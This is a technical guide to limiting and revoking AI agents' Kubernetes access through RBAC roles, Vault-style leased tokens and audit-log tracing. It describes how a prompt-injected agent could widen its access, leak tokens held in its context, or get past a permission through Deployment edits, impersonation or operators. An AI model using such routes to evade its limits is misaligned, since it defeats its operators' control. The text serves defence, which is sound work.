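Some teams instead write such rules for a separately installed policy engine, such as Kyverno. That adds another program with broad permissions. Cohen's *How a URL Parser Differential Broke Kyverno's Namespace Isolation* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let a user confined to one namespace read data from others through Kyverno.

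### Permissions that reach beyond their apparent scope

The policy above applies to one username, so an agent can bypass it by acting under another. Several ordinary-looking permissions allow this, and an agent's role should contain none of them.

Permission to "list" or "watch" Secrets exposes their contents, though people sometimes grant "list" in the belief that it shows only names. Secrets may hold permanent service-account tokens, which is why the built-in role "view" excludes them. *Kubernetes RBAC for AI Agents* (2026), from the operations blog DevToCash, points out a further problem with agents, which is that whatever an agent reads enters the model's context and the saved transcript, and perhaps a third party's API. It adds that teams often put passwords in ConfigMaps, which are meant for ordinary settings. The Role for "shop" grants access to neither Secrets nor ConfigMaps.

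A caller with permission to create "serviceaccounts/token" can issue credentials for other accounts. The "impersonate" verb has much the same effect without a token, because the caller names in the request whom it wants to act as. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, permission to impersonate users or groups cannot be limited to a namespace. Permission to impersonate a service account can be, but the account may itself have rights elsewhere. A newer form of impersonation, in beta and on by default in version 1.36, allows tighter limits. It requires two permissions, and in the example in Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* the caller may impersonate one user only to list and watch pods in one namespace.

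Permission to create pods gives access to the namespace's Secrets and service accounts, as the restart example showed. It can also give access to the node if the cluster accepts privileged pods, which run with few of the usual barriers between a container and its machine. Kubernetes' Pod Security Standards can block privileged pods, but they do not restrict which service account a pod uses. Permission to create Deployments, Jobs and other objects that create pods needs the same caution.

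The "pods/exec" permission lets an agent run commands inside an existing container, using whatever credentials that container holds. Narasimha excludes it from agents' roles, together with Secrets, "serviceaccounts/token" and all RBAC objects. Engineers often open a shell in a failing pod to see what is wrong, but an agent without this permission has to ask a person to look.

"Get" is a read verb, but granting it on "nodes/proxy" lets a caller run commands in every pod on the node through the kubelet API. These commands bypass admission control and the audit log, so neither the restart policy nor a later investigation would catch them.

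The built-in roles are therefore a poor shortcut. Someone who wants an agent to restart Deployments might grant it "edit", which also lets it read Secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace. "View" is safer, but Kubernetes merges into it the rules of other ClusterRoles that carry a certain label, so newly installed software can expand what every holder of "view" can read.

### The rule against granting rights one lacks

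Kubernetes guards against callers widening their own roles. A caller can create or change a role only if it already has every permission the role contains, in the same scope. To bind a role, it must already have all of that role's permissions. Even if the agent in "shop" could edit Roles, it could not give its own Role permission to read Secrets, because it can't read them now.

Two verbs lift the restriction. "Escalate" lets a caller write permissions it does not have into a role, and "bind" lets it attach a role whose permissions it lacks. An administrator can limit "bind" to named roles. This is useful for software that assigns a few prepared roles, but an investigating agent needs neither verb.

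RBAC's safeguard against privilege escalation covers only roles and bindings. When someone edits a Role, the API server checks whether they already hold the permissions it grants, but it doesn't do this for edits to a Deployment. Without an admission policy to prevent it, an agent that can't grant itself access to Secrets can still edit the "web" Deployment so that its pods mount them.

### Broad permissions held by other software

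The agent may also cause changes that its own permissions don't allow, through software that acts on its behalf. A Kubernetes operator is a program that runs an application. It watches for objects of a special type, such as "Database", and changes the cluster to match them. RBAC checks whether the agent may write a "Database" object, but the operator then acts on that object with the operator's own permissions.

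*Breaking the Bulkhead* (Chen, 2026) examined more than 2,000 operators for a flaw in which an operator accepts an object from one namespace and, as a result, acts on another. Over 14% were potentially vulnerable. Although these vulnerabilities are only potential, the finding is a reason to treat "create" permission on an unfamiliar object type as having unknown scope.

Unit 42's *OperTraitors* (Yakim, September 2026) presents OperTraitor, a tool that reads the RBAC settings of operators installed in a cluster or listed in OperatorHub, a public catalogue. The tool uses a language model to compare each operator's documented behaviour with its permissions, and turns the difference into a risk score. Yakim found abandoned and over-privileged operators in the catalogue, and reports that developers often grant wildcard permissions to make installation go smoothly. Because the scores depend on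 a model's reading of documentation, they are better for choosing which operators to inspect than for measuring risk.

One of Yakim's cases has independent confirmation. IBM's Turbonomic resource-management software includes an agent called prometurbo, an ordinary program without a language model. According to *CVE-2026-6389 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), versions 8.16.0 to 8.17.6 could read every Secret in the cluster, and so could anyone who took over the program or its service account. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-6389* (2026) lists 8.18.0 as the corrected version and records no known exploitation as of 1 May.

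Many projects besides Prometurbo request risky permissions. RBAC Atlas' *Threat landscape* (2026), an automated scan of 257 open-source projects for Kubernetes, found permissions that it rates as critical risks in 171 of them, or two thirds. Some of these projects need such permissions to work, and a critical rating does not mean that a project has a vulnerability. Another 54 projects requested no RBAC permissions.

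Yakim expects the problem to get worse as AI-driven operators replace conventional ones. This is a security vendor's forecast, but the reasoning is sound. A conventional operator with too many permissions uses only those its code calls for, unless somebody breaks into it. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so it may use any permission it has.

### What RBAC cannot express

Even a carefully written RBAC role cannot allow a restart of "web" while forbidding other changes to the Deployment, because RBAC has no rules about field values. In "shop", the admission policy enforces that restriction.

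The colleague would also be told not to restart "web" repeatedly. RBAC can't enforce this because it has no counters, so an agent allowed to restart "web" once can restart it any number of times. Admission policies don't count either, but this one could compare the new `restartedAt` time with the previous one and refuse a restart within, say, ten minutes. That would interrupt an agent accidentally stuck in a restart loop, which Narasimha lists as one of ten classes of threat, but it would not stop a manipulated agent, because the caller supplies the time and can falsify it.

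RBAC also cannot enforce the order of an agent's actions. No role can require the agent to read the logs before it restarts anything, because RBAC evaluates each request independently of earlier ones.

Limits on purpose are the hardest to write down. The same restart request can end an outage or prolong it, and the same request to read a log can be made to diagnose a fault or to pass on customers' addresses. Admission control cannot help with the log request because it doesn't apply to reads.

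An RBAC binding has no expiry date. If someone widens the agent's role for a difficult incident, it stays wide until someone narrows it, and every new twenty-minute token carries the extra permissions.

### Fixed roles and changing tasks

The Role for "shop" works because the task is known in advance. Steinder and Franke (2026) doubt that this will usually be so. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, they argue that an agent which discovers and calls interfaces as its reasoning requires "cannot have its permission set declared at deployment time". An investigation of "web" might lead to a full disk on a node, or to a database in another namespace. With a fixed role, the agent gets a 403 when it requests resources the role doesn't cover. People then tend to widen the role until the errors stop.

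A common answer to the complaint about fixed roles is to generate a role for each task. The broker can create the role for a single lease and delete it afterwards, so an agent that needs the database's logs today doesn't keep access to them tomorrow. But someone still has to decide what the task requires. If the agent decides, a malicious log line can make it ask for more. If a table maps each type of alert to a set of permissions, the system is safer, but its roles are fixed again. The broker also needs permission to create roles, which makes its own credential more powerful.

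Steinder and Franke argue for their claim but do not measure how often declared permissions fail in practice. Their argument is convincing for an agent with an open-ended assignment, but less so for routine operations work, where most incidents resemble earlier ones. DevToCash also observes that an agent decides at runtime what to call, but draws the opposite conclusion, that the limit on the agent's requests should be fixed and narrow because nobody can predict them.

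For the agent in "shop", the fixed Role is the better starting point. When the agent gets a 403 from the database's namespace, it can report what it wanted to read and why, and an engineer can grant a second role for that one investigation. Waiting for that grant causes a delay during an outage. If a team grants the same second role every week, the agent should have it from the start.

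## How a broker issues a leased credential

The agent's Role is in place in "shop", but the agent has no token when "web" fails at nine o'clock. It gets one from the broker, which here is HashiCorp Vault. Vault's Kubernetes secrets engine issues service-account tokens, and OpenBao has a nearly identical engine.

### From login to lease

Suppose the agent runs in a pod in a separate namespace, "agents", under a service account named "agent-runner" that has no Kubernetes role. The agent's code, meaning the ordinary program around the language model, gets the credential like this:

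1. It logs in to Vault with the service-account token that Kubernetes mounted into its pod.
2. Vault checks that token with the API server and returns a token of its own, which works only for requests to Vault.
3. The agent's code sends the Vault token with a request to the path `kubernetes/creds/web-investigator`. The last part of the path is the name of a broker role.
4. Vault checks that its policy lets this agent use that broker role.
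5. Vault sends a TokenRequest to the API server, which signs a token for the account "web-investigator" in "shop".
6. Vault records a lease and returns the token.

The answer looks like this, with invented values in the format that HashiCorp's *Kubernetes secrets engine* shows:

```
lease_id                    kubernetes/creds/web-investigator/31d771a6-...
lease_duration              20m0s
lease_renewable             false
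service_account_name        web-investigator
service_account_namespace   shop
service_account_token       eyJhbGci...
```

Afterwards each side holds something different:

| Place | What it holds |
|---|---|
| The agent's pod | The login token, the Vault token, the new cluster token and the lease ID |
| Vault | The login settings, the policy, the broker role, the root credential and the lease |
| The cluster | The service account, its Role and its binding, but no copy of the token |

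Vault must keep a lease for every credential it generates on demand, according to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*. Each lease ID begins with the request path, so an operator can select all the leases of one broker role at once. HashiCorp's *lease* describes a lookup command that prints when Vault issued the credential, when it expires and whether the lease is renewable, but not the credential itself. Because the lookup doesn't reveal the credential, the agent's code can log the lease ID next to the investigation's number. The token itself should never appear in the log.

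### How the agent proves who it is

An administrator tells Vault which service accounts may log in:

```
vault write auth/kubernetes/role/shop-agent \
    bound_service_account_names="agent-runner" \
    bound_service_account_namespaces="agents" \
    audience="vault" \
    token_policies="web-investigator" \
    token_ttl="1h"
```

HashiCorp's *Kubernetes auth method (API)* accepts "*" for service-account names and namespaces. If both are set to "*", any pod that can reach Vault could log in as the agent.

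Vault first compares the login token's audience with the configured audience. If they don't match, it returns a 403. If they do, it sends the token to the API server in a TokenReview call, as HashiCorp explains in a support article. The pod therefore needs a mounted token with the audience "vault". The API server doesn't accept that token for ordinary requests, so a thief who copies it has to go through Vault to reach the cluster.

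The account used to log in to Vault should be different from the account whose tokens Vault issues. HashiCorp advises against logging in to Vault with tokens from the secrets engine, because doing so would create many identities that are hard to manage.

An agent on a laptop or a vendor's platform has no mounted token, so it needs another way to log in to Vault. The AppRole method takes a role ID and a secret ID, but the secret ID is a password that somebody has to store with the agent. That brings back part of the original problem, although the password gives access only to what Vault's policy allows. If the platform gives each program a signed identity token, Vault can check that instead, and nobody has to store a password.

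Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) criticizes agent systems in which requests "are not bound to attested workloads", meaning that the receiver has no proof of which program sent them. The Vault login supplies some of that proof when Vault issues the credential. It verifies the pod's service account but not what the model is doing, so an agent that has just read a malicious log line can still log in. After Vault issues the cluster token, the API server accepts it from anyone who presents it.

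Teams have to judge how many Vault identities to give their agents. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a diagnostic agent that runs each investigation as a separate Job, a Kubernetes object that runs a pod until its work is done. Each Job logs in to Vault at startup. The team considered giving every investigation its own Vault identity but chose a shared one, because the extra security didn't seem worth the work of managing so many identities. The team later saw more value in separate identities, which make it easier to attribute actions after an incident.

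### What the broker's policy should allow

Vault's policy for this agent can be short:

```
path "kubernetes/creds/web-investigator" {
  capabilities = ["update"]
  allowed_parameters = {
    "kubernetes_namespace" = ["shop"]
    "ttl"                  = []
  }
}
```

The first two lines let the agent request tokens through one broker role. With the optional `allowed_parameters` block, Vault accepts only the namespace "shop" and a TTL, and rejects a request that contains any other field. HashiCorp's *Kubernetes secrets engine (API)* lists `audiences` among the fields a caller can set. The caller's choice replaces any default audiences set in the broker role. Without the block, a manipulated agent could therefore request a token for any outside service that trusts "web-investigator".

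### Three ways to produce the token

A broker role works in one of three modes, and the administrator chooses by setting one of three mutually exclusive fields.

| Mode | Field in the broker role | Created for each lease |
|---|---|---|
| Existing account | `service_account_name` | A token |
| New account | `kubernetes_role_name` | A service account, a role binding and a token |
| Generated role | `generated_role_rules` | A Kubernetes role, a role binding, a service account and a token |

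Each row requires more permissions for the broker's own account than the row above it.

**Existing account.** An engineer has already created "web-investigator", its Role and its binding. The broker role only refers to the account:

```
vault write kubernetes/roles/web-investigator \
    allowed_kubernetes_namespaces="shop" \
    service_account_name="web-investigator" \
    token_default_ttl="20m" \
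    token_max_ttl="1h"
```

This mode is the easiest to review because all the agent's permissions are visible in the cluster before the first lease. Its weakness is that concurrent investigations share one username. Binding each token to a Secret, as in the earlier TokenRequest example, would distinguish them, but Vault's engine has no field for a bound object. The decoded token in HashiCorp's *Manage Kubernetes service tokens* contains only a namespace and a service account.

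**New account.** Here Vault creates a fresh service account for each lease and binds it to the existing Role:

```
vault write kubernetes/roles/web-investigator \
    allowed_kubernetes_namespaces="shop" \
    kubernetes_role_name="web-investigator" \
    name_template='web-investigator-{{random 12 | lowercase}}' \
    token_default_ttl="20m" \
    token_max_ttl="1h"
```

Each investigation has its own username in the cluster's audit log, even if all investigations share one identity in Vault. The broker deletes the service account and its binding when the lease ends.

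The new usernames also switch off the admission policy from the previous section. That policy applies to the exact username `system:serviceaccount:shop:web-investigator`, and a generated account has a different one. The agent could then change the container image of "web" although the policy is still installed. By default Vault picks names such as `v-token-auto-man-1653001548-5z6hrgsxnmzncxejztml4arz`, so the configuration above sets a recognizable prefix, and the policy's condition has to look for it:

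```
request.userInfo.username.startsWith(
  'system:serviceaccount:shop:web-investigator-')
```

**Generated role.** Vault creates the Kubernetes role as well, from rules in the broker role:

```
vault write kubernetes/roles/web-investigator \
    allowed_kubernetes_namespaces="shop" \
    generated_role_rules=@web-rules.yaml \
    name_template='web-investigator-{{random 12 | lowercase}}' \
    token_default_ttl="20m" \
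    token_max_ttl="1h"
```

The file `web-rules.yaml` contains the `rules:` block of the agent's Role. An administrator writes these rules once, and in this mode every lease gets the same ones, whatever the task. A team that wants different permissions for a database investigation has to write another broker role and decide which agents may use it.

Moving the rules into Vault also makes them harder to review, because someone who searches the cluster's configuration files won't find this role, and the role exists in the cluster only while a lease is open. The mode suits a team that manages many clusters from one Vault and doesn't want to install the same Role in each. For "shop", where the Role already exists, it adds work with little benefit.

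### Who chooses the namespace

In all three modes, the caller names a namespace in its request, and the broker role limits which namespaces are allowed. Several of HashiCorp's examples set `allowed_kubernetes_namespaces` to "*", which permits every namespace. The caller here is an agent, so with that setting, a log line that leads it to investigate the "payments" namespace may be enough for it to get a token for that namespace.

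That token's permissions depend on the mode. If the broker role names an existing account, the chosen namespace must contain an account with that name. One of HashiCorp's sample configurations works in any namespace because it combines "*" with the account "default", which every namespace has. If the broker role refers to a ClusterRole, the new account gets that role's permissions in whichever namespace the caller picked. A generated role also works in any namespace, since Vault creates it there. With "*", the rules written for "shop" would let the agent read every pod's logs in the control plane's namespace.

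An administrator can also select namespaces by label, for example those labeled `stage: prod`. Vault accepts a namespace if it is in the list or has the label, so a label selector has no effect when the list contains "*".

Even a carefully chosen list of allowed namespaces doesn't confine a caller who can set `cluster_role_binding`. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the broker role allows only the namespaces "default" and "demo", but its type is ClusterRole. A caller who adds `cluster_role_binding=true` gets a binding for the whole cluster, and the tutorial uses the resulting token to list pods in Vault's own namespace. Without the option, the API server returns a 403 for namespaces other than the chosen one. The tutorial presents the option as a feature, and it may be useful to a human administrator.

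The `cluster_role_binding` option works only if `kubernetes_role_type` is ClusterRole. A company that wants to reuse one ClusterRole in twenty shops can leave the type as Role and set `kubernetes_role_ref_type` to ClusterRole. Vault then binds the shared role inside a single namespace, and the caller can't extend the binding to the whole cluster. OpenBao's *Kubernetes secrets engine (API)*, for version 2.6, doesn't list `kubernetes_role_ref_type`, so on OpenBao it is safer to forbid `cluster_role_binding` in the policy, as the `allowed_parameters` block above does.

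The broker role for the agent in the "shop" namespace should allow only that namespace. The caller can then omit the namespace, although older Vault servers still require it, as HashiCorp's *Getting kubernetes namespace is required error when only one namespace is specified* explains.

### How the lifetimes combine

The token's lifetime depends on the agent's request and on settings in both Vault and Kubernetes. Vault starts with the TTL the agent requests. If the agent doesn't request one, Vault uses the broker role's default, or the Vault installation's default if the role has none. Vault then caps the result at the broker role's maximum, or at the installation's maximum if the role has none. Kubernetes then rejects any TTL under ten minutes and shortens any TTL above the cluster's own maximum.

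Suppose the broker role has a default of 20 minutes and a maximum of 2 hours, and the cluster's maximum is 1 hour:

| The agent requests | Vault sends to Kubernetes | The token lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No TTL | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 90 minutes | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | No token, because the request fails |

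The agent's code can determine the token's actual lifetime by comparing its `iat` and `exp` claims. HashiCorp's documentation includes a command that decodes them. Setting the broker role's maximum lifetime no higher than the cluster's avoids the mismatch in the third and fourth rows.

The maximum lifetime is the limit that matters for a manipulated agent, because it can always request a token that lasts that long. The default applies only when an agent doesn't request a lifetime. For "shop", a maximum of one hour is already generous.

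Leaving both fields empty is much worse. In Vault's documentation, the examples where the broker role sets no TTL have leases of 768 hours, or 32 days. That is also the usual ceiling. In an example from HashiCorp's *Tune the lease time-to-live (TTL)*, a database role with a maximum of 2,880 hours still produces a 768-hour lease. OpenBao's *Kubernetes secrets engine* shows the same 768-hour leases. An agent that needs a token for twenty minutes would hold one that lasts 2,304 times as long, and it would still look short-lived because the response would contain a lease and an expiry time. The cluster shortens the token's life only if an administrator has lowered the cluster's own maximum.

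The Vault token from the login also has a TTL. When the token ends, Vault revokes every lease created with it, even if the lease has time left. In the forum thread *LDAP Login Token TTL Should Not Affect Secret Engine Lease TTL*, a user reports that ten-minute login tokens ended leases that should have lasted eight hours. The login role above has a `token_ttl` of one hour so that the token outlasts a twenty-minute lease.

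### When the task takes longer than the token

Vault can renew many leases. It renews the lease on a database password, for instance, by deleting the account later. Nobody can extend a service-account token after it is issued, so Vault marks these leases as non-renewable. Users can't change this because, as the mailing-list thread *Secret leases and renewals* explains, the part of Vault that issues a credential decides whether its lease is renewable.

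If the investigation is still running at 9:17, the agent's code requests a new token, which comes with a new lease. Both tokens work until 9:20, when the first one expires. Requesting the new token a few minutes early avoids a 401 that could otherwise arrive between reading the logs and restarting "web". In the new-account and generated-role modes, the second token also belongs to a different service account, so the audit log shows one investigation under two usernames. A reader can connect them using the lease IDs in the agent's log.

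HashiCorp says that requiring clients to return to Vault regularly makes its audit log more informative. Each return also lets the broker refuse a new token, but Vault will keep issuing them as long as the agent can log in and its policy stays the same. An agent stuck in a loop can therefore keep its access all weekend through a series of twenty-minute tokens.

A deadline on the agent's own pod stops this. In InfoQ's example configuration, Kubernetes ends a Job after 900 seconds. The agent's investigations take between ninety seconds and fifteen minutes, so a twenty-minute token covers any of them without a replacement. The same configuration keeps a finished Job for another hour for inspection. The pod normally remains for that hour too, so a stolen copy of its login token can still pass the TokenReview check until the copy expires or Kubernetes removes the pod. A login token with a ten-minute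 lifetime shortens that period.

### Getting the token to kubectl and not to the model

Many agents use `kubectl`, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes. Its configuration file can name a program that supplies the credential, called a credential plugin, in place of a stored token:

```yaml
users:
- name: web-investigator
  user:
    exec:
      apiVersion: client.authentication.k8s.io/v1
      interactiveMode: Never
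      command: /usr/local/bin/shop-token
```

Before contacting the API server, `kubectl` runs `shop-token`, a small script that requests a credential from Vault and prints it as JSON:

```json
{
  "apiVersion": "client.authentication.k8s.io/v1",
  "kind": "ExecCredential",
  "status": {
    "token": "eyJhbGci...",
    "expirationTimestamp": "2026-10-07T09:20:00Z"
  }
}
```

`kubectl` reads this output itself and puts the token in the request header. The model sees the command `kubectl get pods -n shop` and the list of pods, but never the token.

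The version in HashiCorp's documentation gets a new token on every `kubectl` call, so forty commands in one investigation produce forty leases, all valid at once if the agent works fast. The plugin *kubectl-vault-login* avoids this by saving the token in a file under the user's home directory and reusing it until it expires, but anything running as the same user can read that file.

Like a password, the token should stay out of the model's context, because anything there may reach a saved transcript or the model's provider. InfoQ's team stores each Job's log to read the exact chain of reasoning later, and such a log would preserve any token in the context. A prompt injection can also make the model repeat what is in its context, for example in a web address that it then opens.

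Most such leaks come from convenient shortcuts. If the model itself runs `vault write kubernetes/creds/web-investigator`, the command's output puts the token in the model's context. HashiCorp's tutorial stores the token in an environment variable, which is fine for a person at a terminal, but a model with shell access may print all its variables while debugging a configuration error. A token on the command line can also end up in the shell's history. The agent's own code should therefore call the broker and remove anything that looks like a token from tool output before the model reads it.

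These measures prevent accidents, but a model that can run any shell command as the same user can still run `shop-token` and read its output. A filter won't catch the token if the command encodes it first. Preventing this requires a design in which the agent never receives the token.

### How Infisical compares

Infisical, another secrets manager, also issues service-account tokens on demand. Its *Kubernetes* page describes two credential types. "Static" produces a token for an existing service account, like Vault's existing-account mode. "Dynamic" creates a temporary account and binds it to an existing Role or ClusterRole. The page doesn't describe anything like Vault's generated roles, so somebody has to write every Kubernetes role beforehand.

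| | Vault | OpenBao 2.6 | Infisical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for an existing account | Yes | Yes | Yes, "static" |
| New account for each lease | Yes | Yes | Yes, "dynamic" |
| New Kubernetes role for each lease | Yes | Yes | No |
| TTL if nobody sets one | 768 hours in the examples | 768 hours in the examples | Default and maximum are required fields |
| Namespace | Caller chooses from a list, a label or "*" | Caller chooses from a list, a label or "*" | Fixed for "static", chosen from a list for "dynamic" |

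Infisical's required fields are an advantage because nobody can get a 32-day token by leaving a field out. An administrator can still set a month-long lifetime, but only on purpose. The static type's fixed namespace also means the agent cannot choose a namespace. For the dynamic type, the documentation's sample list of allowed namespaces includes "kube-system", where the control plane's own software usually runs. That entry should not be copied into an agent's configuration.

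Infisical tells its users that deleting a lease leaves the token valid until it expires. According to HashiCorp's and OpenBao's pages, Vault or OpenBao revokes the token when the lease ends. This is easy to misread as meaning that the token stops working even in existing-account mode, where the broker has created nothing in the cluster that it could delete.

For the agent in "shop", the three products differ less than their configurations do, so a team that already runs one has little reason to switch.

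### The cost of new objects

Issuing a token uses almost none of the cluster's resources, because Kubernetes doesn't store it. Service accounts, bindings and roles are stored objects that must be created and later deleted for each lease. HashiCorp therefore recommends its `kubectl` set-up only for broker roles that create a token and nothing else.

InfoQ's cost estimate assumes a team with fifty investigations a day. Suppose each one runs forty `kubectl` commands, the broker uses the generated-role mode, which creates three objects per lease, and every lease runs to its full length:

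| | One lease per investigation | One lease per command |
|---|---|---|
| Leases a day | 50 | 2,000 |
| Objects created a day | 150 | 6,000 |
| Objects present on average, TTL 20 minutes | 2 | 83 |
| Objects present after 32 days, TTL 32 days | 4,800 | 192,000 |

With short leases, a team of this size can tolerate even the wasteful set-up. The trouble starts when an uncached plugin is combined with a missing TTL. A third of those 192,000 objects would be role bindings in "shop", and the API server has to search a namespace's bindings when it authorizes requests there. Neither HashiCorp nor OpenBao gives measurements for this load, so a company with hundreds of agents should test it on a spare cluster first.

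A new binding may also take a moment to take effect in the API server, so an agent that sends its first request immediately can get a 403 for something its role allows. The agent's code should retry that first request once or twice before it reports a missing permission.

Reusing one token for the whole investigation removes most of the overhead. If only one investigation runs in "shop" at a time, the existing-account mode is enough, and it creates no objects. When several agents work there at once, the new-account mode is better because separate usernames are worth the two extra objects per investigation.

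## How revocation works and how long it takes

At 9:06 an engineer finds a suspicious request in the cluster's audit log. The account "web-investigator" read a payment pod's log from an address outside the company's network. The agent's token is valid until 9:20, and the engineer wants to revoke it now. Several investigations can share that account, so the engineer first has to find out which token made the request.

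### Tracing a request to its token and lease

The audit entry looks like this, shortened and with invented values:

```json
{
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-10-07T09:06:12.401877Z",
  "verb": "get",
  "requestURI": "/api/v1/namespaces/shop/pods/payment-5d8f7-q9x2m/log",
  "sourceIPs": ["203.0.113.40"],
  "user": {
    "username": "system:serviceaccount:shop:web-investigator",
    "extra": {
      "authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id":
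        ["JTI=5b0f6c1e-93a7-4d52-8c1b-2f7e60a4d918"]
    }
  }
}
```

The last field holds the token's `jti`. The API server wrote the same identifier to the log at nine o'clock, when it issued the token:

```json
{
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-10-07T09:00:00.118304Z",
  "verb": "create",
  "requestURI":
    "/api/v1/namespaces/shop/serviceaccounts/web-investigator/token",
  "user": { "username": "system:serviceaccount:vault:vault" },
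  "annotations": {
    "authentication.kubernetes.io/issued-credential-id":
      "JTI=5b0f6c1e-93a7-4d52-8c1b-2f7e60a4d918"
  }
}
```

*KEP-4193* lists this search as one of the reasons for adding the identifier. If the caller in the second entry also used a service-account token, the engineer can look up that token's `jti` the same way and work back to the first credential in the chain. The feature has been stable since Kubernetes 1.32. The proposal spells the annotation's name two ways. The spelling above is current, and a search for the older `authentication.k8s.io/issued-credential-id` would find nothing on a current cluster.

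All of this depends on an audit log, which Kubernetes writes only if an administrator has configured one. The log should record only metadata for token requests, because if it also records response bodies, it will contain every token the cluster issues.

The cluster's records trace a token only as far as Vault's own service account, because the TokenRequest contains no lease ID. In the two modes that create an account for each lease, an engineer can find the lease directly from the username, because Vault returns the account name and the lease ID in the same response. Vault's audit log replaces most values with keyed hashes, but the engineer can have Vault hash a known name and then search the log for that hash.

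In existing-account mode, the engineer has to match timestamps, so two investigations that started in the same second look alike. The agent's code can prevent this by decoding each new token and logging its `jti` next to the lease ID. The `jti` grants no access, so it is safe to log.

### What an operator can delete

Nobody can alter a stolen token, so to revoke one before it expires, an operator has to delete something in the cluster that the token depends on.

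| Deleted object | Effect on the token | What the thief receives |
|---|---|---|
| The Secret, Pod or Node the token is bound to | Ends every token bound to that object | 401 |
| The service account | Ends every token issued for that account | 401 |
| The role binding | Removes the permissions that binding gave | 403 |

Kubernetes has no command that revokes a token by its `jti`, but a single token can be revoked by deleting the Secret it is bound to, provided no other token is bound to that Secret. The Kubernetes documentation seems to contradict itself on this point. One passage says individual tokens can't be revoked because the cluster keeps no central record of them, while another recommends binding a token to a Secret so that it can be revoked.

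Deleting the service account is the documented method for a token with no bound object. The operator then creates the account again under the same name. The new account has a new uid, so the old tokens stay invalid, while the role binding refers to the name and works as before:

```
kubectl -n shop delete serviceaccount web-investigator
kubectl apply -f web-investigator.yaml
```

Any other investigation running under "web-investigator" gets a 401 too and has to request a new token.

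Removing the role binding takes away the permissions it granted, but the token still authenticates. It keeps any permissions from its groups or other bindings, and it still works at outside services that accept its audience. If the operator restores the binding at 9:15 so that the next investigation can start, the stolen token regains its permissions for five minutes. During an incident, though, removing the binding lets the engineer watch what the thief tries next, because the audit log still shows the `jti` for a 403, whereas it records a 401 without a username.

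Deleting the agent's pod, which is in the namespace "agents", invalidates only the token the agent uses to log in to Vault. The cluster token from Vault is not bound to that pod, so the advice to delete a pod whose token is no longer trusted does not work for the cluster token.

### What early lease revocation does in each mode

An operator can revoke one lease or every lease of a broker role:

```
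vault lease revoke kubernetes/creds/web-investigator/31d771a6-...
vault lease revoke -prefix kubernetes/creds/web-investigator/
```

HashiCorp states that when a lease ends, Vault deletes the objects it created for it, and OpenBao's documentation describes the same behaviour. What this does to the token depends on the mode:

| Mode | Deleted in the cluster | The token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Existing account | Nothing | Valid until it expires |
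| New account | Service account and role binding | Rejected |
| Generated role | Service account, role binding and Kubernetes role | Rejected |

In the first row, Vault creates nothing in the cluster that it could later delete. HashiCorp's page doesn't explain how this affects the token. Its demonstration shows a token getting a 401 after its lease ended, but the lease had run its full length, so the token had expired anyway. Infisical's warning about its own leases also applies here.

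A team can test its own set-up in a minute with a harmless token. It requests a credential, revokes the lease and then sends a request with the old token:

```
curl -s -o /dev/null -w "%{http_code}\n" --cacert ca.crt \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $OLD_TOKEN" \
  https://cluster.example:6443/api/v1/namespaces/shop/pods
```

A 200 response means the token still works. The test uses `curl` because `kubectl` may also send an engineer's client certificate, which could make the request succeed even if the token has been revoked.

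`vault lease revoke` is therefore the wrong tool for the engineer at 9:06 in existing-account mode. Vault would report success and remove the lease from its list, while the thief could go on reading logs until 9:20. Vault's server log would also show "revoked lease" followed by the lease ID, as in the forum thread *Vault expiration revoked lease logs*, but that entry confirms only that Vault has closed its own record.

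### Stopping new tokens first

If the engineer deletes and re-creates the service account while the agent can still reach Vault, a manipulated agent or a thief who copied the agent's Vault token can request another service-account token. Vault checked the pod's identity at login, and in the set-up for "shop" the resulting Vault token lasts an hour, even if someone deletes the pod.

The engineer should end access in the order the agent obtained it. Deleting the agent's Job stops the program, and its login token stops working shortly afterwards. Revoking the Vault token blocks further requests to the broker and revokes the leases obtained with that token. If nobody knows which Vault token the thief has, `vault lease revoke -prefix auth/kubernetes/login` revokes all tokens from that login method, but this also logs out every other program that uses it. The engineer then deletes the service account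 in the cluster.

The first step works only if Vault checks login tokens with the API server. Some administrators use Vault's JWT login method instead, which verifies the signature with the cluster's public key and never calls TokenReview. Vault then accepts a deleted pod's login token until it expires. In that case, the engineer should also remove the agent's role from the login method until the incident is over.

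### A Secret for each token

Binding each token to a Secret of its own lets an operator end one investigation under a shared account. By hand, it takes three commands:

```
kubectl -n shop create secret generic investigation-0900

kubectl -n shop create token web-investigator --duration=20m \
  --bound-object-kind=Secret --bound-object-name=investigation-0900

kubectl -n shop delete secret investigation-0900
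```

The first command creates an empty Secret, the second issues a token bound to it, and the third revokes that token. Creating another Secret with the same name doesn't revive the token, because the token contains the old Secret's uid.

Vault's engine can't request such a binding, so a team that wants one has to write a small broker or extend the plugin. The broker has to record which Secret belongs to which lease and delete the Secret when the lease ends. A missed deletion does little harm, because the token still expires on schedule and only an empty Secret remains. This is safer than the new-account mode, where an account that isn't deleted keeps its permissions in the cluster.

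The new-account mode can also end a single investigation, and it needs no extra software. Secret-bound tokens are better for teams that want to keep one reviewed service account and one binding. Either way, the broker needs more permissions in the cluster than it does to issue plain tokens.

### How quickly a deletion takes effect

If deleting a Secret or service account removes it immediately, the API server rejects the token within seconds. Most of the remaining delay comes from a cache, because the API server reuses a successful authentication result for ten seconds by default. Each API server has its own cache, so one server can accept a stolen token just after another has rejected it.

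Software can add a finalizer to an object, which is a marker that makes Kubernetes keep a deleted object until some clean-up is done. Until then, the object stays visible with a deletion time in its metadata. Kubernetes accepts tokens that depend on the object for up to 60 seconds after that time, then refuses them, even if a broken finalizer keeps the object there for days.

Revoking a token by deleting its pod takes longer, because Kubernetes sets the pod's deletion time to the end of its shutdown period, normally 30 seconds. If the pod's node is unreachable and the pod isn't removed, the token can keep working for 90 seconds after the delete command, plus any caching time.

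| Who checks the token, and what was deleted | Longest normal delay |
|---|---|
| API server, Secret or account gone at once | About 10 seconds |
| API server, Secret or account held by a finalizer | About 70 seconds |
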